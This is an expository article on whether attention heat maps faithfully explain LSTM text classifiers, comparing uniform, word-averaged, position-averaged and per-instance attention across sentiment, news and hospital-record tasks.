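# Frozen attention weights as a diagnostic: averaged versus per-instance attention in explaining text classifiers

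## How an attention classifier reads a text, and what its heat map claims

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or hospital records of patients with and without diabetes. Many neural classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word in the text an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weights in a text sum to 1, and a word with a larger weight counts for more in the result. Because the weights are easy to print over the text, people often present them as the reason for the prediction. For example, they might say that a review was classified as negative because so much of the weight fell on "waste".

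Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether the weights can be read that way. One way to test this is to freeze the weights, which means setting them in advance instead of letting the model compute them for each text. An experimenter can make them all equal, use averages over a dataset, or take them from another text or model, and then see what happens to the predictions. If the model predicts as well with the averages as with the weights it computes for a particular text, the computed weights reveal little about why that text got its label.

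### From words to a prediction

Most of the dispute concerns one design, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with their experiments in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) rebuilt the same model for their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

The model first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in most of Jain and Wallace's models) that is the same wherever the word occurs. The embeddings then go into a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a pair of networks that take in the words one at a time and carry a running memory from each word to the next. One runs from the first word to the last and the other runs backwards. At each position $t$, the model joins their two outputs into one vector, the hidden state $h_t$. This vector sits at the position of word $t$ but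 also carries information about the words around it, which makes the LSTM a contextual encoder and causes much of the trouble discussed later.

The attention layer turns each hidden state into a single number, the attention score:

$$a_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $b$ are parameters that the model learns in training. (Jain and Wallace also tried another common formula, the scaled dot product, with generally comparable results.) The softmax function converts the scores of one text into its weights:

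$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(a_j)}$$

The model multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds them all up, and passes the sum through a last layer with parameters $\theta$:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability, for instance 0.01 for "positive". Training adjusts all these parameters together, with only the correct labels to go by. Nobody tells the model which words ought to get large weights.

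A word's attention score goes into the softmax and its attention weight comes out, though Wiegreffe and Pinter call the output "attention scores". The weight depends on the scores of the other words in the text. If a word has a score of 2 and the two other words in the text have scores of 0, its weight is 0.79. If the other two words have scores of 3 and 0 instead, its weight drops to 0.26. Adding 10 to every score in a text changes no weight. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, therefore treat the score as the measure of a word's absolute importance and the weight as a measure of its importance relative to the other words in the text. They mostly study a model without an LSTM, in which embeddings go straight to the attention layer, so a word has the same score in every text. With an LSTM in between, the score also depends on the neighbouring words.

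Sun and Lu point out something else that follows from the formulas. Before $\sigma$, the output is just a sum over positions:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

They call the second factor, $\theta \cdot h_t$, the word's polarity score. It is positive if the word pushes towards one class and negative if it pushes towards the other. Each position contributes its weight times its polarity. In a two-word text with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and polarities 0.1 and −2, the contributions are 0.07 and −0.6, so the text is classified as negative because of the word with the smaller weight.

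### What a heat map asserts

A heat map prints the text with each word shaded according to its weight, but doesn't show the polarities. Researchers still use these maps. For a course project, Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*, built nearly the same classifier as the one above from a sample of 50,000 video game reviews. Their maps shade "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in a positive review and "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative one, and they conclude that this confirms the model's interpretability. In medicine, where more is at stake, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, call their survival model interpretable on the grounds that its attention weights highlight the information in a patient's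 records that matters most to the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call heat maps "claims" that rank the parts of a text by how much they mattered to the model's decision. The claim, which can be false, is that the highest-ranked words are more responsible than the other words in this text for this one prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call an explanation of that scope "local" and one that describes how a model works across all its data "global".

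The contextual encoder makes even the shading ambiguous. Each weight applies to a hidden state, which can also carry information from other words, but the map displays the weight on a single word. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A large weight on that vector does not show that "movie", and only "movie", was important.

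A heat map can still look right, and Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that forecasts rain and gives the anger of the god of thunder as the reason. If the system does make its forecasts on that basis, the explanation is faithful but implausible, and its designers need to know about it. The video game heat maps, by contrast, are plausible because "terrible" and "boring" are the words a person would underline, but that doesn't show that the model relied on them.

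Asking experts does not solve this problem. Paolo and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how far clinicians agreed with the importance that the attention weights assigned, which is a sensible test of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

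Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness graded rather than judged pass or fail, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees, and adds that a check on an explanation is useful only if it can refute the explanation. Frozen weights can provide such a check.

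### Six tasks and three measures

Jain and Wallace covered question answering and inference between sentences as well as classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only six binary classification tasks, which recur throughout the debate. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) consists of single sentences and IMDb of whole film reviews, both labelled negative or positive. AG News articles are classified as world or business news, and 20 Newsgroups posts as being about baseball or hockey. The other two tasks use discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. In Diabetes, the classifier predicts whether the patient has a diabetes diagnosis, and in Anemia, whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic. The "positive" class is having the disease in Diabetes and the class named second in the other tasks.

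| Task | Average length (words) | Training texts (negative / positive) | Test texts (negative / positive) | F1 of the LSTM | F1 if every text gets the positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 | 863 / 862 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| IMDb | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 | 2,184 / 2,172 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| AG News | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 1,900 / 1,900 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 716 / 710 | 151 / 183 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
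| Diabetes | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 | 1,295 / 319 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 | 460 / 802 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

F1 measures how well a classifier does on one class, here the positive one. It combines precision (of the texts the model labels positive, the share that really are) with recall (of the texts that really are positive, the share the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

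Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one class is rare. The game review classifier of Oktarian and colleagues is right 83% of the time, yet fewer than half of the reviews it labels negative are actually negative, and its F1 on that class is 0.63. The last column of the table, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, gives a floor for judging later results. An F1 of 0.80 would be very good on Diabetes but close to worthless on Anemia.

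The other two measures compare one model, or one set of weights, with another. Total variation distance (TVD) tells how far apart two predictions are:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

where $i$ runs over the classes. With two classes this is simply the difference in the probability of "positive", so predictions of 0.90 and 0.85 have a TVD of 0.05. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) does the same job for two sets of attention weights over one text. It measures how far each set lies from their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

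$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \| \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \| \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \text{KL}[p \| q] = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.693, when no word has weight in both. In a two-word text, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a JSD of 0.37.

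### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a heat map is faithful, the words with large attention weights should also be important by other measures. They used two, gradients and leave-one-out. The gradient for a word measures how much the output changes when that word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is a cruder measure that deletes the word, runs the model again, and records the total variation distance (TVD) between the old and new predictions.

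For each text, they then compared the words' rankings by weight and by importance using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that, ties aside, the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. The averages below list the negative class first.

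| Task | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and leave-one-out | No contextual encoder: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
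| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

Attention weights agree with gradients only to a limited extent, and on 20 Newsgroups they hardly agree at all. On SST, the correlation is statistically significant in fewer than 60% of sentences, partly because the sentences are short, averaging 19 words. On the long hospital records, it is significant in every record but still modest.

Noise could lower $\tau$, because most words in a discharge summary hardly matter and $\tau$ counts the order of the unimportant ones too. Jain and Wallace concede this, but they note that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which generally agree with each other much better than either does with the attention weights. They also concede that neither measure is the ground truth about a model, that the agreement might be stronger among the top few words, and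 that nobody can say how high $\tau$ must be for a heat map to count as reliable.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word by itself, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 (last column), which suggests that the LSTM is a source of the problem. *AttentionDep* (2025), a paper on classifying depression severity, notes that researchers disagree on whether attention weights show importance. It argues mathematically that they do, because the derivative of the output with respect to a feature contains that feature's weight as a factor. This is correct for a hidden state, as long as the weights stay fixed. It applies to words only if each word affects the output solely through its own position. In an LSTM, a word also affects the output through its neighbours' hidden states, which are scaled by the neighbours' weights.

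By the same argument, some of the high agreement in the last column is built in, because the attention weight is a factor in those gradients. Leave-one-out scores don't contain this factor, yet the simple encoder still shows much higher agreement with them, by about 0.375 on average across Jain and Wallace's datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of Jain and Wallace's work convincing and did not challenge it, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) also note in their overview of the dispute, *Is Attention Explanation?* Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the experiments that shuffled or replaced the attention weights of single texts, and they first wanted to know whether a classifier with equal weights would do just as well.

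A correlation of 0.4 leaves open why the weights track importance to the extent that they do. The model may compute each word's importance separately for each review, or it may have learned that "terrible" is the kind of word that matters and give it a high score wherever it appears. Sun and Lu asked whether some quantity independent of the instance could capture a word's importance across a whole corpus. If one can, the shading on a single review may amount to looking up each word's score in a fixed list for the whole dataset.

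## What can be frozen, and what each comparison shows

The most direct way to test whether a heat map only reflects a fixed list of word weights is to make the classifier use such a list, with each word given its average weight. Researchers have also frozen attention in several other ways, and the same drop in accuracy can mean different things depending on which weights they used and whether they retrained the model.

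### Where the frozen weights come from

Uniform attention is the simplest choice. Every word in a text of $T$ words gets the weight $1/T$, so the last layer receives the plain average of the hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with uniform weights from the start. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, put uniform weights into models that were already trained, and Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried both.

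Word-averaged attention needs a trained base model to copy from. Let $\bar\alpha_w$ be the mean weight of word $w$ over all its occurrences in some collection of texts. The averages for the words of a new text will rarely sum to 1, so the experimenter rescales them:

$$\tilde\alpha_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_{w_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_{w_j}}$$

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, apply this method to language models, which predict the next word instead of a label. In these models, each word has its own set of weights over the words before it, so the averages are taken for pairs of words, but the rescaling is the same. They impose the averages on trained models without retraining them. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) averages each word's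 attention over the test texts and compares the result with ratings of how pleasant the word is, but doesn't test whether a model could work using these averages.

The result can depend on how the averages are computed. If they come from the test texts themselves, the average for a word that occurs only once is its original weight, so the model keeps some of the per-instance information the experiment was meant to remove. If they come from other texts, some test words will be rare or missing there. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention only for the 1,000 most frequent tokens (words or pieces of words), which make up about 65% of the text for one family of models they tested.

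Average weights also depend on text length. An unremarkable word gets a weight of about 0.2 in a five-word text and 0.02 in a fifty-word text, so a word that appears mostly in short texts will have a high average even if it is unremarkable. Averaging the scores before the softmax avoids this, but adding a constant to every score in one text changes the averages without changing that text's weights. In the model without an LSTM that Sun and Lu studied, a word has the same score in every text, so averaging the scores would leave every weight unchanged. We therefore know without an experiment that this model's heat map is a fixed list of word scores, rescaled to each text.

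Position-averaged attention gives each position in a text its mean weight across texts, whatever word appears there. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, applied this to transformers, the networks behind modern language models, which have many attention mechanisms ("heads") side by side. They trained only a new classifier on top and left the rest of each network unchanged. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, froze some heads at their averages halfway through training, then continued training the rest of the model. They found little difference between averaging weights and averaging scores when they froze at most a quarter of the heads.

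The weights can also come from another text. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models that apply the attention weights from one fixed web passage to every text. These weights are the same across texts but change during training, because the model still learns how to weight the passage. Similarly, Jain and Wallace shuffled a text's own weights among its words, which keeps the weights as uneven as before but assigns them to different words.

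Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights that an LSTM model had computed for each text and imposed them on a simpler model without an LSTM. These guide weights are frozen but not averaged, so they keep what is specific to each text.

| Frozen weights | Do they differ between texts of equal length? | When the experimenters imposed them | What they trained with the frozen weights in place |
|---|---|---|---|
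| Uniform | No | Training and test, or test only | The whole model, or nothing |
| Word-averaged | Yes, because the words differ | Test only | Nothing |
| Position-averaged | No | On a finished model, or from halfway through training | A new classifier on top, or the rest of the model |
| Another text's | No, if one text supplies them all | Training and test | The whole model |
| The text's own, from another model | Yes | Training and test | The whole simpler model |

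### Two pairs of reviews

A toy classifier shows how these replacements differ. Its output is the weighted sum of word polarities, with "great" at +2, "dull" at −2, and "film", "trailer" and "truly" at 0. In the first two reviews below, an adjective next to "film" gets a large weight and one next to "trailer" gets a small one, which makes sense if the review is about the film. The averages are computed separately for each pair of reviews.

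| Review | Computed weights | Output | Uniform | Word-averaged | Weights of the other review in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great film dull trailer | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| great trailer dull film | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| truly great film | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.67 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| truly dull film | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.67 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

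The first review's output is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Averaging gives "great" and "dull" a weight of 0.4 each, so their contributions cancel and the classifier can no longer distinguish the two reviews. Swapping the weights flips both predictions. A list of words can't restore the distinction, because both reviews contain the same four words.

In the second pair, the computed weights already equal the averages, so averaging changes nothing. The heat map for "truly great film" correctly highlights "great", which decides the prediction, but anyone with the list could have drawn it without running the model on that review.

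### What the gaps measure

Going from uniform to word-averaged attention adds the model's fixed preferences for certain words. This raises the output from 0.67 to 1.6 in the second pair and has no effect in the first. Going from word-averaged to per-instance attention adds the weighting that depends on the particular text. This has no effect in the second pair and accounts for the entire effect of attention in the first. The gap between word-averaged and per-instance attention is the one relevant to the heat map of a single review.

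Position averages need more care because important words move around. In "truly great film" the largest weight is on the second word, so the position averages are also 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and this example can't show whether the model gives more weight to adjectives or to the second position. "Great film truly" would separate the two. Word-averaged attention still puts 0.8 on "great" and gives +1.6, while position-averaged attention puts 0.8 on "film" and gives +0.2. A model that only looks words up in a list can therefore do badly under position-averaged attention, so the drop in performance reflects the loss of word preferences as well as of anything specific to the text.

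Xue and colleagues built a model that falls between fixed and fully per-instance attention. It computes attention from the word embeddings alone, so the weights depend on which words the text contains but not on the network's representations of their context. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it was about two percentage points more accurate than the models that use the same weights for every text. So attention's apparent adaptation to each text is partly a response to which words the text contains.

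Fixed attention weights can't do some tasks. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) attributes most of the shortfall of constant attention to its inability to form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The position of that earlier occurrence varies from text to text. Classifying film reviews relies much less on this kind of copying than predicting text does, so results from language models may not hold for classifiers and need to be checked.

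Another text's weights make a rougher test. They flip the predictions for the first pair of reviews, where context matters, but they would also break a classifier that uses only a fixed list if the important words were in different places in the two texts. A drop shows that the match between weights and words matters, but not where the match comes from. Guide weights test whether the original model's weights are useful to a different model, rather than testing the original model itself. The right baseline is therefore the different model with uniform weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter's code runs with a separate command.

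### Retraining or replacing at test time

Retraining a model with frozen attention weights tests whether a model could do without per-instance attention. People often cite this as if it were the same experiment as replacing the attention weights of a finished model, which tests whether that particular model relies on per-instance attention.

Using uniform attention in both training and testing can give very different results from imposing it only at test time. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 points when Vashishth and colleagues trained and tested the classifier with uniform attention, and by 6.3 points when they imposed it only at test time. On Yelp reviews, the losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points. Classifiers can therefore do both tasks nearly as well without learned attention, but those trained with it do use it. On the short sentences of SST, the two losses were about equal, at 1.0 and 0.8 points.

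The results on hospital records are more drastic. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained with uniform attention on Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. When Tutek and Šnajder changed the attention weights of trained models on the same task, every change reduced F1 to 0. A handful of words identify the positive cases, and in a record of average length a uniform weight is only about 0.0005.

Test-time replacement is the relevant experiment for the heat map of an existing classifier, but it probably exaggerates how much the weights matter. The last layer was trained on sums in which a few words dominate, and uniform weights produce a kind of input that was absent from training. Part of the drop in performance may come from this mismatch rather than from losing information about the text that the weights carried.

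Retraining has the opposite fault, because the rest of the model can learn to compensate for the missing weights. Vashishth and colleagues describe attention over a single text as a gate, a number computed from a hidden state that then scales the same hidden state. Training can build this scaling into the hidden state itself. The toy classifier with uniform attention gave "truly great film" only 0.67, but if retraining raises the polarity of "great" from 2 to 4.8, the output returns to 1.6. The word preferences are then stored in the word vectors instead of the attention weights. A retrained model that does just as well with uniform attention is therefore no evidence that the base model's attention weights had no effect.

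A large loss after retraining is stronger evidence that the model needs per-instance attention. On questions about CNN news articles, where the relevant words depend on the question, Vashishth and colleagues found that uniform attention lowered performance by 55.9 points when imposed only at test time and by 30.8 points after retraining.

Some designs let a model adjust to frozen weights more than a finished classifier can, but less than full retraining allows. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier that could adjust to the frozen weights, but the layers below it couldn't. Li and colleagues let most of the model adjust for half a training run. Both sets of results show how well a model performs after this partial adjustment.

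### Context that stays in the word vectors

The toy classifier gave each word the same polarity everywhere. In an LSTM classifier, a word's polarity also depends on its neighbours, and this dependence causes most misreadings.

Suppose the polarity of an adjective is 3 (or −3) next to "film" and 1 (or −1) next to "trailer". With the averaged weights of 0.4 for each adjective, "great film dull trailer" gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and "great trailer dull film" gets −0.8. The original toy classifier produced the same outputs with per-instance weights. The noun next to each adjective still decides the outcome, but now through the vectors. Equal accuracy under averaged weights therefore does not show that a model ignores context. Hassid and colleagues make the same point about their transformers, in which each word's vector still depends on all the other words when attention is constant.

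Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden state through the last layer on its own, as though it had all the attention weight. In one example from SST, most individual words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. For correctly classified texts, a single word's hidden state gave an average probability of 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, where 0.5 means undecided. If nearly every hidden state already contains the answer, nearly any set of weights will produce it.

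Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On IMDb, F1 fell only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1 out of 100, but replacing the trained model's attention weights with uniform ones now lowered it by 56 points instead of 10. In the model without the penalty, adding LSTM layers reduced the IMDb drop from 10.0 points with one layer to 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. They call the experiments with extra layers preliminary, but the pattern is what one would expect if the encoder spreads the information needed for classification across the hidden states before attention is applied.

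The arithmetic behind this is short. Let $\mu_w$ be the average vector of word $w$ over all its occurrences. The difference between what attention produces for this text and what a purely average account would produce splits into two parts, in a decomposition that Adler and colleagues derive for transformers and that carries over to the classifier:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t - \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \mu_{w_t} = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t)\, h_t + \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t\, (h_t - \mu_{w_t})$$

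The first sum on the right is the part due to unusual weights, and the second is the part due to unusual vectors. Freezing the attention weights removes only the first. On ordinary web text, Adler and colleagues attribute a bit more than a third of the deviation to the vectors, both in GPT-2 (0.11 out of 0.29, as a cosine distance averaged over heads) and in Gemma-2-2B (0.18 out of 0.47).

Their own replacement averages the vectors that attention passes on as well as the weights, so an unchanged result is stronger evidence that attention is doing nothing specific to the text. During roughly the first hundred training steps of the Pythia language models, this replacement made next-word prediction practically no worse, even though the models were learning fast. At that stage, attention was doing nothing specific to the text, at least for the frequent tokens that the experiment covered. Soon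 afterwards, the replacement began to make predictions worse.

A classifier experiment can address the same problem by limiting how much context reaches the vectors. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained some classifiers with encoders that draw on the full sequence, and others in which a word's vector takes in at most two neighbours on each side. The guide-weights test removes the neighbours entirely.

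### The same score with different predictions

Accuracy and F1 are computed over a whole dataset, so they can stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose the correct label for both "great film dull trailer" and "great trailer dull film" is positive. The toy classifier gets the first right and the second wrong. If the two reviews swap attention weights, it gets the first wrong and the second right. Accuracy is 50% both times, even though both predictions have changed.

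Two versions of a classifier can be about equally accurate and still disagree on many labels. The IMDb classifier of Vashishth and colleagues was 90.7% accurate with learned attention and 89.9% accurate after retraining with uniform attention, so the two versions mislabeled 9.3% and 10.1% of the reviews. The share of labels that changed could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 19.4%, if they never overlapped. It can't be determined from the accuracy figures alone, and the difference is considerable for anyone who wants to know about one review.

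An experiment with frozen weights should therefore also report how often the two models give a text the same label, and the average TVD between their predictions. The TVD captures changes in probability that don't change the label. For example, the model with uniform attention still labels "truly great film" positive, but the probability of that label drops from 0.83 to 0.66.

These figures need a baseline when the experimenter has retrained the model, because two training runs never give exactly the same classifier. For another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models only to reproduce the base model's predictions, and the average TVD on the test texts was still 0.011 on IMDb and 0.032 on SST. If a retrained model with frozen weights differs from the base model by about that much, it matches the base model as closely as a model trained to copy it.

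Average agreement across texts can still hide the texts where per-instance attention matters. If 95% of a dataset looks like "truly great film" and 5% like "great film dull trailer", a model with averaged weights will agree with the base model on almost every text. The disagreements will be among the 5%, where the base model's weights depended on the individual text.

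## Equal weights: does the classifier need attention?

Before judging any heat map, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether their six tasks require attention. They trained the LSTM classifier with uniform attention and changed nothing else in the design. The table gives F1 on the positive class.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Loss | Share of the gain over the floor that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
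| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 84% |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 76% |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 90% |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 95% |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 99% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 97% |

The floor in the last column is the F1 of a classifier that labels every text positive. Equal weights reduce raw F1 most on Diabetes. The loss relative to the floor is largest on Anemia, because labelling every record positive already gives an F1 of 0.78 there. On SST and the two news tasks, the uniform model loses almost no F1.

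The three tasks with the longest texts have the three largest losses, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study a task in which each positive text hides a weak signal of strength $s$ in $R$ of its $T$ words, and everything else is random noise. Averaging over the text shrinks the signal to $sR/T$ but shrinks the noise in the same direction only to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

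$$\frac{sR}{\sqrt{T}}$$

If the number of telltale words stays the same as the text gets longer, their strength has to grow with the square root of the length for averaging to keep working. With attention, it only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. By the first formula, the same five words stand out about a tenth as much in a Diabetes record of 1,858 words as in an SST sentence of 19. The formula doesn't predict the size of the losses in the table, because the model in this theory has no LSTM, which could spread the signal to neighbouring positions before the averaging.

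### The argument from necessity

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the baseline to decide which datasets belong in the dispute. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a classifier with equal weights does as well on a dataset as one with learned weights, attention is unnecessary for that dataset.
2. If attention is unnecessary, the model isn't using the capacity that the attention layer provides, and there is no point in looking to its weights for an explanation.
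3. So if heat maps fail a test on that dataset, for instance because someone can shuffle the weights without changing the predictions, the failure is no evidence against attention as explanation in general.

They found little or no benefit from attention on AG News, 20 Newsgroups and SST. They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

This is a reasonable rule for choosing test cases. If almost any weights work for sorting world news from business news, results on that task reveal little about tasks where the weights matter. But a retrained baseline can show only that attention is unnecessary for a task, not that the original model doesn't use it.

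Vashishth and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment on AG News. Retraining with uniform attention lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Imposing uniform attention on the finished model lowered it by 0.7 points, raising the error rate from 3.6% to 4.3%. The effect is small, but it means the trained model relied slightly on its attention weights, even on a dataset that Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded.

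*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a sharper example from outside text classification. It examines transformers trained on strings of brackets, a task that earlier work had shown uniform attention can solve in principle. Forcing every head in the trained models to attend uniformly made some models worse on unfamiliar strings and others better. The effect depended on what each model's attention had learned to do. Heads that detected violations of the bracket rule helped performance, while heads of another kind hurt it. We therefore can't tell which models rely on their learned weights just from knowing that equal weights can solve the task.

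### How small is a small loss?

Wiegreffe and Pinter give one F1 score per model, without error bars. They trained eight models from different random seeds, but used them to compare attention weights, not F1. On 20 Newsgroups, uniform attention lowered F1 by 0.008, or about three of the 334 test posts. On IMDb, their reproduction of Jain and Wallace's ordinary classifier scored about 0.02 higher than the original, a difference nearly as large as the drop from uniform attention.

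Their other results give a rough idea of the noise. Among the models they trained to copy the base model's predictions, the five SST models with the least pressure to change the attention weights scored between 0.816 and 0.828. That range is wider than the SST loss of 0.009. The five comparable Diabetes models scored between 0.769 and 0.781, all far above the uniform model's 0.706, so the Diabetes loss is probably real. (Models that copy the same original may well vary less than independently trained ones.)

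Vashishth and colleagues' results would also have changed how the datasets were sorted. Their ordinary model's accuracy was 83.4 ± 0.5 on SST and 90.7 ± 0.7 on IMDb, and retraining with uniform attention lowered it by 1.0 and 0.8 points, which makes IMDb the borderline case. Their hierarchical model, which applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, did 0.2 points better on IMDb with uniform attention in training and testing. A cut-off based on losses this small could easily admit or exclude a dataset by chance.

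### What the owner of a heat map should conclude

Suppose a newsroom has trained this classifier on AG News and prints its attention heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter exclude AG News from the general debate about attention, but their reasoning still implies that the newsroom shouldn't trust its maps. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so for this dataset their advice is the same as Jain and Wallace's.

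A misleading heat map can do harm. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised them for giving weight to words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the heat maps no longer highlighted them, and people who looked at the maps wrongly concluded that the classifiers were unbiased.

People still justify using attention with claims that a uniform baseline would test. Oktarian and colleagues added attention to their game review classifier, arguing that words do not contribute equally to a review's polarity. That's true, but a classifier with equal weights can also account for this through the words' polarities. In medicine, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) mentions both sides of the 2019 dispute and maintains that attention visualisations remain relevant for biomedical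 texts.

### Single texts, pairs of texts and translation

Vashishth and colleagues suspected that the dispute had focused on the wrong kind of task. They compared classification of single texts with tasks that involve two texts, and with translation. Besides uniform weights, they tried random weights (numbers drawn between 0 and 1 and rescaled to sum to 1) and permuted weights (the model's own weights shuffled among the words). In the table, the first figure in each pair is the change in score when they used the altered weights in both training and testing, and the second is the change when they used them only in testing. The scores are accuracies, except for the two translation tasks at the bottom.

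| Task | Learned weights | Uniform | Random | Permuted, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −1.1 / −0.9 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 / −6.3 | −0.6 / −6.4 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 / −0.7 | −0.0 / −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 / −6.3 | −0.4 / −6.4 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 / −42.9 | −41.6 / −43.1 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 / −28.7 | −26.7 / −28.6 | −27.6 |
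| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 / −55.9 | −30.9 / −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 / −29.4 | −10.1 / −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 / −11.8 | −8.8 / −11.9 | −12.1 |

Random weights hurt the classifier's performance about as much as uniform ones. Rescaled random numbers rarely give any word more than twice the average weight, and their effects largely cancel out in a long text, so the random condition is nearly the same as the uniform one.

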